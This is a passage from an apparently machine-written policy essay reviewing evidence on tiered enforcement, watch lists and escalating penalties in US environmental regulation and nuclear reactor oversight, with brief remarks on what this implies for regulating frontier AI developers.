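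The Canadian province of Manitoba had almost no strict tier for petroleum storage sites. Operators there have to reconcile their fuel deliveries, sales and stocks, because a gap may mean a leaking tank. Between 1983 and 1998 the province responded to 97% of violations of these rules with a warning, according to Eckert's *Essays on the implementation of environmental regulations in Canada*. In *Inspections, warnings, and compliance* (2004), Eckert analyzed the inspections and warnings as a system in which a site's record affects the penalties it faces. Inspections deterred later violations slightly, even though prosecutions were rare. Harrington's model would also predict a small effect, since a regulator that almost never prosecutes keeps the expected fine close to zero.

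Company size may matter too. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) studied compliance with air pollution rules at 116 US paper mills and found that mills belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections. Frontier developers are mostly large firms or have large backers, so this result is discouraging for a regulator that relies on audits alone.

### One fine and a whole state's mills

Data on water pollution are better than data on air pollution because large US mills have to report their own discharges every month, including months when no inspector comes. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses reports from 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 23 state and federal jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. The mills recorded 423 violations of their limits on organic waste and suspended solids. Regulators inspected each mill about once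 a year, issued 44 formal orders or notices, and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000. Total fines came to about $2,700 per violation.

In a simple regression, mills that inspectors had visited more often in the past year were more likely to violate, as would happen if inspectors targeted likely violators. To correct for this, Shimshack and Ward allowed for the fact that some mills always get more inspections than others. They also predicted each mill's inspections from how often inspectors visited other mills in the same jurisdiction that month, which shouldn't depend on whether this mill was in trouble. After these corrections, mills with more inspections in the past year violated less.

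Fines reduced violations far more than inspections did. One additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and by a little under a third in the year after that. The raw data are similar, with violation rates 62% lower in years after a fine than in other years. Formal orders and notices, which cost a mill no money, had no detectable effect.

The other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward argue that mills don't know how tough their regulator is and learn it partly from what happens to their neighbours. Enforcement leverage would predict a larger improvement at the fined mill, because a mill with a recent violation should have more to fear from the next one than a neighbour with a clean record. Any such difference was too small to detect, although with only 24 fines the study could have missed a moderate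 one. The effect of the regulator's reputation doesn't require tiers, and it could be strong in an industry of ten firms that watch each other closely.

A fine may also be part of a wider crackdown that doesn't fully appear in the data, which include only formal sanctions. If a new agency head fines one mill and warns the others by phone, violations fall across the state and the regression attributes the drop to the fine.

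The mills could also have lied in their reports. Employees who falsify them risk prison, and Shimshack and Ward found that mills did not report significantly more violations when an inspector was present, even in the year after a fine. But they acknowledge that a mill that quickly cut its emissions for the visit would pass this test.

### The challenge from Norway

In an average month, only about 2% of these mills were in violation even though fewer than 6% of violations led to a fine, which looks like another case of the Harrington paradox.

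The contrast seems even sharper in Norway, which Nyborg and Telle (2003) describe in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*. When the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority finds a violation, it normally sends the firm a letter describing the problem and the possible sanctions. It prosecutes only if the firm fails to fix the problem or the case is extraordinarily severe. The law allows plant closures, confiscation of profits, fines and imprisonment, but the authority hardly ever uses them, and most firms comply after the letter.

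Their model shows why this need not be a paradox. The average fine per violation is a poor measure of what a persistent violator would face, because a regulator doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, compliance costs each of them $20,000, and every dollar the regulator spends on a prosecution adds two dollars to the fine. With a prosecution budget of $200,000, the regulator can fine 10 violators $40,000 each, which makes violating more expensive than complying. If 25 firms violate, it can fine each of them only $16,000, and violating becomes cheaper than complying for everyone. The tipping point is 20 violators. With fewer than that, firms settle into full compliance and the regulator spends almost nothing, but with more, all the firms end up violating while the regulator spends its whole budget.

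A count of fines doesn't show whether a regulator is weak or its threat is working, or how close the regulator is to the tipping point. That matters because recovering from a collapse in compliance is expensive. In this example, deterring a single violator takes a budget of $10,000, while restoring compliance once everyone violates takes $10 million.

Warnings make a collapse less likely because they spare most accidental violators from prosecution. If each of the 1,000 firms violates by mistake 1% of the time, the regulator faces about ten accidental violators per period, and by chance the number could exceed 20. If it prosecutes only firms that violate again after a warning, it can expect one accidental case every ten periods. Avoiding a collapse is therefore a reason to be lenient towards first violations, and Harrington's model doesn't include it. A watch list that grows too long for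 a fixed number of audits creates the same kind of trap.

Nyborg and Telle assume that the regulator checks every firm in every period, so they explain how a few prosecutions can be enough, but not how a few inspections can be. If inspections are rare, a firm that expects only a warning can violate without penalty until it is inspected, as firms do in Harrington's base tier.

### How the EPA's list worked

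The EPA started its own watch list in January 2004. In 2003 the head of the agency's enforcement office had asked for a way to track plants that were breaking the rules and had not faced timely action from any regulator, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Should Assess the Utility of the Watch List* (2013). The list was a set of monthly reports covering the Clean Air Act and the main federal laws on water pollution and hazardous waste. Most states enforce these laws themselves, so the list was largely a way for the EPA to check on the states, unlike the kind of list Harrington had in mind.

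A plant had to meet two conditions to get on the air list. First, regulators had to suspect it of a *high priority violation*, a category the EPA defined in 1998. *EPA's Clean Air Act Watch List* (2011), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter to its clients, lists the ten kinds, which include building or modifying a plant without the required permit, breaking the standards for hazardous air pollutants, violating an earlier order, and keeping records so badly that it obstructs enforcement. "Chronic or recalcitrant" violators could also qualify through several lesser offences if the EPA and the state agreed. Second, 270 days had to pass after the discovery without formal enforcement action.

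Priority status was closer to Harrington's strict tier than the watch list was. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) compared manufacturing plants using federal records from 2007 to 2014. Priority violators averaged 1.12 inspections per quarter, other violators 0.27 and compliant plants 0.2. Average fines per inspection for the three groups were $5,941, $302 and $45, respectively. The watch list added another layer for cases where this stricter treatment had stalled.

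| | Harrington's watch list | High priority status | EPA watch list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What puts a plant on it | A failed audit | Suspicion of a serious violation | A serious violation with no formal action for about 270 days |
| What takes a plant off it | A clean audit, with probability u | Resolving every outstanding violation | Usually formal enforcement or a corrected record |
| What changes for the plant | More audits, heavier fines or both | More inspections and heavier fines | Federal and state officials discuss its case |
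| Who knows | The firm | Anyone who searches the EPA's public database | Officials only, until November 2011 |

A plant could do little to get off the air list by behaving well. EPA's fact sheet *Watch List Management Tool* (2011) explains that self-correction was a way off the list mainly under the water pollution law. Plants usually left the air list when a regulator took formal action against them, which is nearly the opposite of Harrington's reward for a clean audit. EPA also warns that being listed did not prove a violation or mean that a plant posed a greater risk than other priority violators.

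### How the list became public, and why it ended

For nearly eight years, only officials saw the list. According to a former EPA enforcement official quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, the agency feared people would take the list for a "most-wanted list". State officials disliked it because it could make them look slow.

The Center and the radio network NPR obtained the July and September 2011 versions of the air list through a Freedom of Information Act request and published them in early November. The July list had 416 plants. By September, 81 of them had left and 48 others had joined, so the two versions together named 464 plants. In an analysis carried by KPBS (2011), the two newsrooms counted more than 1,600 high priority violators nationwide, about a quarter of which were on the list. Nearly 300 of the violators had held priority status for at least ten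 years.

Within days the EPA began posting current lists on its website, and it then updated them monthly. It published each facility's name and location but, as the Center for Public Integrity reported, kept the reasons for each listing confidential. EPA's *CAA Facilities on the Active November 2011 Watch List* (2011) includes refineries and coal-fired power plants, but also a hospital in Harlem, Oberlin College, a Smithsonian museum and a car dealership in California.

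Many plants apparently did not know they were on the watch list. About a third of the plants the reporters contacted replied, and most of those said they did not know why they were listed. MarkWest Energy Partners, a gas processor with three plants on the July list, said it knew of no outstanding violations. All three were off the list by September.

The public list lasted about two years. In September 2013 the EPA's Inspector General reported that it couldn't conclude whether the list had helped. The number of listed plants had fallen in some regional programmes and risen in others, and poor data might explain the differences. Four of the ten regional offices mentioned plants that stayed listed after the EPA had passed their cases to another office, such as the Justice Department, or put the plants under a consent decree. In late 2013 the EPA took the computer systems behind the list offline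 and put the list on hold.

The following autumn, the agency decided not to bring back the watch list. In *OECA Response to OIG Report 13-P-0435*, Giles (2014), then head of enforcement at the EPA, calls the list "too rigid and static" and says that maintaining it took more effort than it was worth. Errors in state data had made the list artificially long, and it didn't explain why each plant was on it. According to the attached assessment, the list may also have discouraged officials in some states from identifying and reporting serious violations.

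### What listing did to the plants

The EPA couldn't determine from its internal reviews whether the watch list worked. Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, studied the list and its public release as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control change conditions for some plants. She estimated that initial listing lowered the average probability of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points, and that the public release lowered it by 15 to 23 points.

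These are large effects for a list that carried no fines of its own. The first is hard to attribute to leverage, because plants didn't know about the list. If listing changed behaviour before late 2011, it presumably did so through officials. The EPA would ask a state why a case was overdue, the state would call the plant or send an inspector, and the plant would fix the problem or agree to a schedule. The effect would then come from extra scrutiny, which the second tier in Harrington's model provides, rather than from plants complying to stay off the list.

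The effect of the release is harder to determine, because several things changed at once. Plant operators learned that their plants were on the list and that the EPA was following their cases. Environmental groups and plaintiffs' lawyers got a list of targets, and Arnold & Porter warned its clients to expect citizen suits and claims for injuries from toxic pollution. An environmental lawyer told the Center that local newspapers and officials began asking questions. States also came under pressure, because no regulator had formally acted on any of the listed cases in nine months. Publicity usually means the reaction of customers and neighbours, which was only part of this. The public could already see in the EPA's database which plants were high priority violators, so the release added little news about the pollution itself.

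Still, full compliance depends on the listing cost S, which was close to zero before November 2011 and clearly above zero afterwards. Exposure backed by lawsuits may be a stronger sanction than the photographs in the laboratory tournaments. Evans's estimate is the better guide to how companies react.

### Plants that would have improved anyway

Plants are listed when their records are bad. If bad spells usually end on their own, a plant's record will improve after listing even if the list does nothing, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose that 12% of plants with an open violation return to compliance each quarter without prompting. Of 100 newly listed plants, all in violation by definition, 88 would still be in violation a quarter later. A researcher who compared them with ordinary plants would credit the list with a fall of 12 percentage points, which is in the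 middle of Evans's range for listing.

The right way to measure the effect of listing is to compare listed plants with unlisted plants whose violations were equally serious and equally old. Unlisted plants like these are scarce, because a priority violator that isn't listed either has a more recent violation or has already faced formal action. Plants with recent violations probably recover quickly more often, and plants that have faced formal action have an extra reason to improve, so a comparison with either group would tend to understate the effect of listing. A comparison with all plants would overstate it.

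The nine-month wait helps, because plants that recover quickly can resolve their cases before being listed. The public release is also useful as an experiment, because a journalists' records request set its date, not the plants' behavior. But the exposed plants were still a selected group with old, open cases, and cases close over time. Of the 416 plants on the July 2011 list, 81 had left by September, before the public knew the list existed. Leaving the list isn't the same as returning to compliance, but it shows how much these plants' records could change without publicity.

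Some of the measured improvement may also have come from corrected records rather than fewer violations. A state might have settled a case and never told the EPA, leaving the violation open in the database. Listing prompted officials to find and correct such errors, and the release gave plants a reason to look for them too and report them through the EPA's website. In the data, a corrected record looks the same as a plant that has stopped violating. EPA staff often complained of bad data, so corrections could account for a good part of the measured effect, particularly after the release.

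### The states were on the list too

The EPA has formal powers over lax states but rarely uses them. *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement* (Evans and Stafford, 2019) tests whether the list served as an informal substitute. It uses event studies, which compare behaviour before and after the same kind of event across many cases, with events based on the main criteria for listing. The average state regulator acted in ways that reduced the chance of its plants appearing on the list. The change in enforcement was larger in Texas than in California.

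The list seems to have given the EPA leverage over the state agencies it supervised, which knew the list's rules long before the plants did. A state could keep a plant off the list by taking formal action within 270 days, as the EPA wanted. It could also classify fewer violations as high priority or record them more slowly, and the EPA worried in its own assessment that some states might. All of these would shorten the list, but only formal action would address the pollution. A regulator of AI companies that relied on outside auditors and published a list of overdue cases would give the auditors the same choice.

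### When Florida raised its penalties

Blundell's study comes closer to testing tiers, because the penalties changed for only one tier. In June 2012 the EPA reviewed Florida's environmental agency, found that it wasn't dealing with high priority violations promptly and that its penalties didn't follow national policy, and wanted revised procedures by June 2013. Inspections of Florida's priority violators rose from 2013 and their average penalties from 2014, while treatment of other plants in violation hardly changed. One manufacturer, which had just paid a penalty four times as large as its previous one, told investors that air rules were becoming "increasingly stringent."

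Blundell compared the change at Florida's plants after the review with the change at plants in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina, and in a second test with the change at similar plants that an algorithm selected. If, without the review, Florida's plants would have changed as much as the other states' plants did, the difference between the two changes is the effect of tougher penalties. Compliance rose in every group of Florida plants, by between 0.15% and 43.1%. The largest gains were among priority violators and other plants that had been in violation. Emissions of harmful pollutants fell by about 31%.

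Any theory of deterrence predicts that heavier penalties reduce violations, so Blundell looked for evidence of leverage in which plants responded. In the two-tier example, increasing the watch-list fine from 300 to 400 raises the highest cost at which a listed firm complies from 352.5 to about 475, so the firms that change their behaviour have high costs, between those two figures. Under flat auditing with the same number of audits, the same increase moves the threshold only from 88 to 117, so the firms that respond have fairly low costs. In Florida, the plants with the highest expected compliance costs improved most, which is consistent with leverage.

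This is the best field evidence that plants look ahead as Harrington assumed, though Blundell notes that it doesn't rule out other theories. Nobody can observe a plant's compliance cost, so the test relies on a proxy. Florida's agency may also have gained a general reputation for toughness, as Shimshack and Ward would predict, and that could have affected the dirtiest plants most because they had the most room to improve. Estimating the value of escalation itself requires a model of how plants plan ahead, which Blundell has estimated with two colleagues.

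The neighbouring states are also imperfect controls. Their average penalties for priority violators fell sharply in the same period, so the comparison is between a state that was getting tougher and states that were getting more lenient. However, the difference between the changes in penalties was not statistically significant. Florida's crackdown could also have affected the controls. The Darden School of Business describes 2018 research by Evans and colleagues in which enforcing the water pollution law in one state raised pollution from plants in the same industry elsewhere. If Florida's crackdown moved some production to Georgia, pollution there would rise and the Florida policy would look more effective than it was.

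Florida's plants had little warning of the change, and Blundell found that the improvements continued into 2017 and that economic shocks didn't explain them. However, Blundell counts every quarter after the June 2012 review as "after", but the higher penalties appear only in 2014. Any earlier improvement must have come from the extra inspections or from plants that expected the penalties.

### Violations that nobody inspected

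All the air pollution studies depend on someone noticing a violation. The federal records combine regulators' findings with plants' own reports. A plant's status becomes "unknown" when regulators are overdue in evaluating it. Blundell counts unknown as compliant, following the EPA's practice and Evans's earlier study.

Suppose regulators are overdue to inspect 30 of 100 plants and find violations at 7 of the other 70. The record shows 93% compliance because it counts the overdue plants as compliant. If the overdue plants violate as often as the rest, true compliance is 90%. If half of the overdue plants violate, it is 78%. Statistical comparisons between states or years cannot recover the true figure, because the missing violations are not in the data.

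Violation records depend on inspections, but this is probably less of a problem for measuring the effect of a listing than it seems. Officials inspect listed plants more closely and should find more violations there, so a fall in recorded violations is encouraging. The problem is greater for the plants that get less attention as a result. If a regulator moves inspectors from the base tier to the watch list, violations in the base tier go unrecorded, and the scheme appears to improve compliance in both tiers. Blundell's emissions figures offer a partial check, since they don't depend on anyone classifying a plant as a violator. The water studies avoid most of the problem because mills have to measure their own discharges, but few other rules cover anything as easy to measure.

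A watch list aimed at full compliance is meant to keep plants that aren't on it from violating, and the records are least informative about this effect. Evans's estimates are mainly about plants that were on the list. Blundell does examine plants with no recorded violation before the review, but their records couldn't improve, so an estimated gain can only mean that fewer of them went on to violate than in the other states. Regulators would have caught a violation only if they had checked.

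## What escalation was worth in air pollution enforcement

Blundell's Florida study has no comparison group without escalating penalties, so it can't show what the whole system was worth. To estimate that, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used structural estimation. They modeled the choice a plant faces, searched for the costs that would make the modeled plants behave like real ones, and then reran the model under rules that no regulator had tried.

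Researchers can infer what a repair costs from how plants respond to fines. As a simplified example, suppose repairing a faulty process would save a plant $300,000 in expected fines where regulators are lenient and $500,000 where they are strict. If plants make the repair only where regulators are strict, it must cost them between those two figures. Researchers can then use that range to predict what plants would do under a different schedule of fines, provided that plants do decide by weighing the repair cost against expected fines.

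### Three statuses

An oil refinery in Texas illustrates the existing rules. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, a pipeline leaked benzene and other compounds, and regulators made the refinery a high priority violator. The next year it had a small release like earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. The refinery left high priority status in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

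Blundell and colleagues used federal records on 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries, from the start of 2007 to September 2013. In each quarter a plant is in compliance, a regular violator or a high priority violator. About 88% of the plants never left compliance, and only 4.2% were ever high priority violators. The table combines figures from the 2020 paper and a 2019 draft.

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
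| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all plant-quarters | 95.6% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Chance of an inspection in a quarter | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a new violation in a quarter | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Average fine per quarter, including plants that paid none | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of an investment in a quarter | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

Priority violators face average fines about 13 times as high as regular violators do, although their pollution does only 1.7 times as much damage.

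A plant can't leave high priority status until it has resolved all its violations, including those too minor to have put it there. In the data, no priority violator left that status without having invested in the previous quarter. Of those that had invested, 49% returned to compliance, 26% became regular violators and 25% remained priority violators.

The link between investing and leaving high priority status is partly true by definition. The EPA's records don't list investments, so Blundell and colleagues inferred one when officials marked a violation as resolved, issued a permit for major building work or released a plant from high priority status. They checked these inferences against Texas's records of pollution-control equipment. Among plants in both sets of records, 45% of the inferred investments had a matching equipment installation within a year. The rest may include repairs and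 changes of procedure, or cases that officials simply closed.

### What the designation costs a plant

In each quarter of the model, the regulator inspects a plant with a probability that depends on the plant's status, record, industry and region. It may then find a violation, impose a fine or change the plant's status. A plant that is out of compliance decides whether to invest, weighing the cost against the inspections, fines and time in high priority status that it expects to avoid. The model discounts the future by 5% a year.

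Each of these things costs some plants more than others. Blundell and colleagues calculated how a plant would behave under each of 10,001 combinations of costs, then found the mix of combinations that best matched the records. In that mix, six combinations account for nearly 98% of plants.

The estimates express each cost to a plant as an equivalent fine. For the most common combination of costs, which covers 44% of plants, an investment is equivalent to a $450,000 fine, an inspection to a $37,400 fine, and each quarter in high priority status to a $5,600 fine. For another 17% of plants, an investment is equivalent to a smaller fine, $218,000, but each quarter in high priority status is equivalent to a larger one, $38,500. About 2% of plants would accept a $324,000 fine to avoid one quarter in that status. Averaged over the six combinations, high priority status costs about $23,500 a quarter,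 and this 2% of plants accounts for more than 25% of that average.

These amounts probably understate the cost to plants in ordinary dollars, because a fine also brings legal bills and bad publicity. In a survey that Blundell and colleagues cite, plants that spent anything on air pollution equipment spent $1.1 million on average. Comparing that with the $450,000 estimate suggests that each dollar of fines costs a plant about $2.40.

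The designation is the closest match in the field evidence to the listing cost S. Extra inspections bring the total to about $17,000 a quarter for the most common kind of plant, though the inspection estimate is uncertain. In the version of the model where all plants have the same costs, an inspection costs only $8,200, and the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Being a priority violator costs the most common kind of plant roughly $25,000 more per quarter than being in compliance, including fines. An investment that ended this extra cost immediately would pay for itself in about four and a half years. A plant that discounted the future by 25% a year would not invest, even if it would otherwise remain a priority violator forever. Blundell and colleagues assumed a 5% discount rate instead of estimating it. If real plants are less patient, investment must cost them less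 than the model suggests.

### Enforcement without escalation

Escalation can reduce fines by giving plants time to fix problems. Suppose 100 plants each develop a fault that costs 100 to fix. If the regulator charges 100 for every quarter in which a plant has a fault, each plant pays once when the regulator discovers the fault, then fixes it to avoid paying again. These fines total 10,000 and change nothing, since no plant could have acted sooner. If the regulator instead charges nothing at first and 100 if the fault is still there a quarter later, every plant makes the repair and nobody pays a fine.

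To estimate the saving in practice, Blundell and colleagues removed escalation from the model. In this version, regular and priority violators face the same fines if they are in the same region and industry and their violations have the same expected harm. Priority designation itself costs nothing, but inspectors still visit priority violators more often.

| Outcome per quarter | Existing rules | No escalation, same total fines | No escalation, same pollution damages | Fines on priority violators doubled |
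| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants in compliance | 95.1% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| High priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Plants inspected | 9.4% | 20.5% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| Average fine per plant | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
| Average pollution damages per plant | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million | $1.48 million |

If the regulator imposes the same total in fines but stops escalating, pollution damages rise by 164%. Much of the increase comes from a feedback loop. When some plants put off repairs, the same total is spread over more violators, which gives other plants less reason to make repairs. The average violator pays about $6,500 a quarter under the existing rules, but less than $1,000 in the new steady state. Nyborg and Telle's fixed prosecution budget produces the same kind of collapse.

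If the regulator instead raises fines enough to return damages to their old level, it has to impose 519% more in fines, or about six times as much. This figure applies to an agency that won't accept more pollution, while the 164% figure applies to one that can't or won't impose more fines. The required increase is 284% for utilities and 1,094% for mining and extraction.

Steeper escalation would add little. Doubling the fines on priority violators raises total fines by 13% and lowers damages by 3.3%.

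Blundell and colleagues also tried the textbook alternative of fining violators for the extra damage they do. That would cut damages by about 14%, but average fines would be 173 times as high. If the regulator scaled these fines down until damages matched the existing level, it would still impose 394% more in fines than it does now. Damage-based fines are not much higher for priority violators than for regular ones, so they give plants little reason to make repairs before being designated priority violators.

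### How hard to press repeat offenders

The small return from doubling fines fits with a study of water pollution, *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018). The study starts from the fact that fines burden the regulator, because they take up staff time, lead to negotiations and appeals, and draw complaints from industry and politicians. The regulator bears this burden only when somebody violates, so the threat of a fine is easy to maintain against a plant that violates once in 20 years and hard to maintain against one that violates every eight months.

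Shimshack and Ward's data cover 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 states from 2000 to 2006. Under the Clean Water Act, these plants report their own discharges, so regulators learn of violations at little cost. Shimshack and Ward counted only serious violations and called a plant a frequent violator if it had four or more, as about a fifth of plants did. Frequent violators paid an average of $3,076 per violation, and the others paid $498. Both averages include violations that went unpunished.

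To measure how plants respond to fines, they used the fines that each state had recently imposed on other plants, as in their earlier study of paper mills. They then asked what it costs to prevent one more violation by raising the expected fine slightly. If P is the expected fine per violation, V the number of violations per plant per month, and γ the fall in V when the logarithm of P rises by one, the extra fines imposed for each violation prevented are

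P(V/γ − 1).

For frequent violators this is 3,076 × (0.1307/0.0115 − 1), or about $32,000. For the others it is 498 × (0.0041/0.00059 − 1), or about $3,000. Frequent violators respond more in absolute terms, but the regulator has to collect the higher fine from them far more often. If it wants to minimise violations, it should shift some effort towards making rare violators expect a fine.

This conflicts with Harrington's advice to waive the fine for a first violation, which assumes that fines cost the regulator nothing. It doesn't mean that rare violators should pay as much as frequent ones, and Shimshack and Ward explicitly say so. Their result is about small changes from existing practice. Most of the tenfold gap exists because frequent violators already face fines six times as high, and the regression assumes that each doubling of a fine prevents the same number of violations. If both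 groups faced the same expected fine and violated as often as they do now, the gap would be about 1.7 to 1.

A more serious limitation is that plants in their model can't change groups. No plant complies in order to leave the harshly treated group, so the model omits enforcement leverage. Shimshack and Ward got broadly similar estimates when they reclassified plants by their violations in the past year, but this doesn't add the missing incentive. Their calculation is therefore somewhat biased against escalation, but it is still a good reason not to keep raising penalties on the worst offenders just because the law allows it.

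### What the air pollution estimates rest on

The estimated 164% rise in damages depends heavily on letting costs differ between plants. When Blundell and colleagues gave every plant the same costs, removing escalation raised damages by only 21%, and the standard error was too large to rule out no change. Fines still had to rise by about 370% to hold damages constant, so the finding about fines is more robust. The version with different costs is more believable, because some plants invest repeatedly while others in the same position rarely do, and a model with identical plants reproduces this poorly. But even in that version, a rough 95% range for the rise in damages runs from about 10% to over 300%.

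The damage figures also depend on how much each plant pollutes in each status, which the model sets to the current average for similar plants in that status. Among utilities, priority violators do about $97 million of damage a quarter and compliant plants about $15 million. Some of this difference must come from size, because a large power station pollutes more even when it complies and has more equipment that can fail. When the model moves a small power station into high priority status, it may assign it the pollution of a much larger one, so the 164% figure is probably too high. This should affect the 519% figure less, because the share of plants in each status stays close to what it is now.

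Another assumption has the opposite effect. In the model, compliant plants fall into violation by chance and can do nothing to prevent it, so escalation can only make violators repair things sooner. The model leaves out any plant that maintains its equipment better for fear of becoming a priority violator, although a list that aims at full compliance relies on this fear. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that they may understate the value of escalation because they can't observe how the rules affect small improvements to plants' processes.

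The model also assumes that plants know how regulators behave. If every plant overestimated all fines by the same factor, the estimated cost of a fine would offset the error and the percentages wouldn't change, but the dollar figures would. For example, a plant that invests to avoid an expected $900,000 in fines, when the true figure is $450,000, is willing to pay twice what the model estimates.

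Plants may not realise that penalties escalate, since many didn't know why they were on the EPA's watch list. Priority violators may invest more often simply because the EPA sets deadlines in their cases, for its officials as well as for the plants. Officials under a deadline will press harder for repairs and take more care to record resolved violations, which the model counts as investments. If so, the model attributes to fines an effect that comes partly from the deadlines, and equalising fines would do less harm than it predicts. Blundell's Florida results fit leverage, which suggests that deadlines aren't the full explanation.

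### Saving fines and saving audits

The regulator in Harrington's model can impose fines easily but has few audits. Blundell and colleagues study an agency for which fines are a burden to impose. They don't test whether it could inspect less, because their model holds the chance of an inspection in each status at its historical level. They had to, because a regulator that inspects less often also finds different violations, and the records can't show which ones it would have missed.

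Inspections double when escalation ends and total fines stay the same, but only because many more plants become priority violators, which inspectors visit more often. The comparison at equal pollution damages is more useful to a regulator short of auditors, and there escalation saves 84% of the fines but only about 5% of the inspections. An agency free to impose fines six times as high could therefore drop escalation with little change in its inspectors' workload.

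A regulator with a low fine cap wouldn't have that option, so escalation would be worth more. How much more depends partly on which plants are inspected. In these data, roughly 86% of inspections were at plants in compliance, and only about 7% were at priority violators. Based on Harrington's model, moving inspectors from compliant plants to violators might save some visits.

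## Tiered oversight of nuclear plants

Nuclear reactors are a closer match for frontier developers than the thousands of plants in the air pollution records. The United States has only 95 reactors, and a single failure at one could be a disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses and inspects them, has tried two kinds of tiers. Starting in the 1980s, it kept a watch list of problem reactors, which it replaced in 2000 with a system of published rules.

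### The watch list of problem reactors

From 1986, the NRC's senior managers met twice a year to discuss reactors that seemed to be getting less safe, and put the most worrying ones on a watch list. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Nuclear Regulation* (1997). At the time, 14 of the country's 110 reactors were on the list. Over 11 years the managers had listed 41 reactors, and 24 of those had stayed on the list for at least two years. Two reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama had been on it for ten years.

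In Harrington's model, a firm joins the list by failing an audit, but the NRC had no precise criterion for listing a reactor. Its managers weighed inspection reports, periodic ratings and indicators such as the number of safety system failures, then used their judgment. Arthur Andersen, a consulting firm that reviewed the managers' meetings for the NRC, found ten unlisted reactors whose indicators resembled those of listed ones.

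Listing brought more inspections, letters from the NRC and much public attention, but no automatic fine. Its effect on share prices is unclear, because the nearest evidence, Rothwell (1989), covers automatic shutdowns after equipment failures between 1978 and 1985. Compared with other nuclear utilities, the owner's daily share return fell by 0.24% after two trading days and rose by the same amount four trading days later, once investors learned that the reactor was undamaged. Investors might worry more about a listing that lasts for years.

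GAO's main criticism was that the managers listed plants too late. They discussed the Salem plant in New Jersey and the Millstone plant in Connecticut for three to four years before listing them, and by then the owners had shut both down. They never listed the Cooper plant in Nebraska, which closed for nine months in 1994 and 1995 over long-standing safety failures. An NRC study found that the indicators of many listed reactors had worsened significantly one to two years before listing.

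The NRC was slow partly because reactors have backup systems, which made its staff confident that a plant with several faults was still safe. It also accepted promises of improvement, and at Millstone a new plan or a change of managers would persuade officials to wait another year or two. In 1993 workers there tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix a steam leak without stopping the reactor, and eventually made the leak worse. An inspector told GAO that the NRC's senior inspector at the site had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled him. The NRC later fined the plant $237,500.

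That fine was less than the cost of one idle day, which the NRC estimated at $249,000 to $310,000 in operating costs and replacement power. A plant that avoided a day's shutdown by breaking the rules would have saved money even if it was certain to be fined.

### Colours and columns

The Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000, was meant to sort plants without relying on judgment. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), critics had found the old ratings inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque.

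Every reactor gets a *baseline* programme of inspections, whatever its record. The inspections cover seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. These include preventing events that strain the safety systems, keeping those systems ready, preparing for emergencies and protecting the site from sabotage. In 2000 the baseline took about 2,165 hours a year per site.

The NRC grades each inspection finding by how much it matters for safety. Green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. Every quarter, plants also report performance indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, which get colours in the same way. A table called the *Action Matrix* uses the colours to place each reactor in one of five columns, each with its own response. The next table gives the rules from NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter issued in May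 2026, and the number of reactors in each column for 2025 from NRC (2026).

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does | Reactors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the plant identified itself | Baseline inspections only | 90 |
| 2 | Any other white result | Inspects the plant's analysis of the causes and its repairs | 5 |
| 3 | One yellow result | Also checks for itself how far the problem extends | 0 |
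| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | Inspects the whole plant's performance and safety culture, and gets written commitments | 0 |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the plant will protect the public | Orders a shutdown | 0 |

The five reactors in column 2 were Hope Creek in New Jersey, one South Texas Project reactor, V.C. Summer in South Carolina and both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee. The NRC assigned these columns before it relaxed the rules on white findings in January 2026.

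A reactor moves up as soon as its results meet the criteria for a higher column, and it can skip columns. One red finding moves it from column 1 straight to column 4. To move down, it has to pass the follow-up inspection for its column. If an indicator returns to green before that inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the indicator's previous colour, which keeps the reactor in the same column.

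Leaving column 4 takes longer. The owner normally meets the NRC's commissioners within six months and pays for an outside assessment of its safety culture. The NRC then lists the owner's promised repairs in a letter, and the reactor stays in column 4 until inspectors confirm that the owner has carried them out, even if no findings remain open. The NRC expects real improvement to take more than several quarters, according to the manual. It may keep some of the stricter oversight in place for up to two years after the reactor leaves column 4.

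Officials can depart from the response prescribed for a plant's column, but they can't change the column itself. The agency's executive director has to approve each exception, and the NRC publishes the reasons. This makes it harder for the NRC to be quietly patient with a plant, as it was with Millstone.

### How this differs from the models

In Harrington's scheme, firms in the base tier break the rules, and the regulator saves audits by tolerating this. The NRC can't tolerate violations at a reactor, so it heavily inspects even the plants in column 1, its base tier. That column holds 90 of 95 reactors, so most inspection hours go to plants with clean records. The NRC's tiers direct extra scrutiny to a few plants but save little inspection time.

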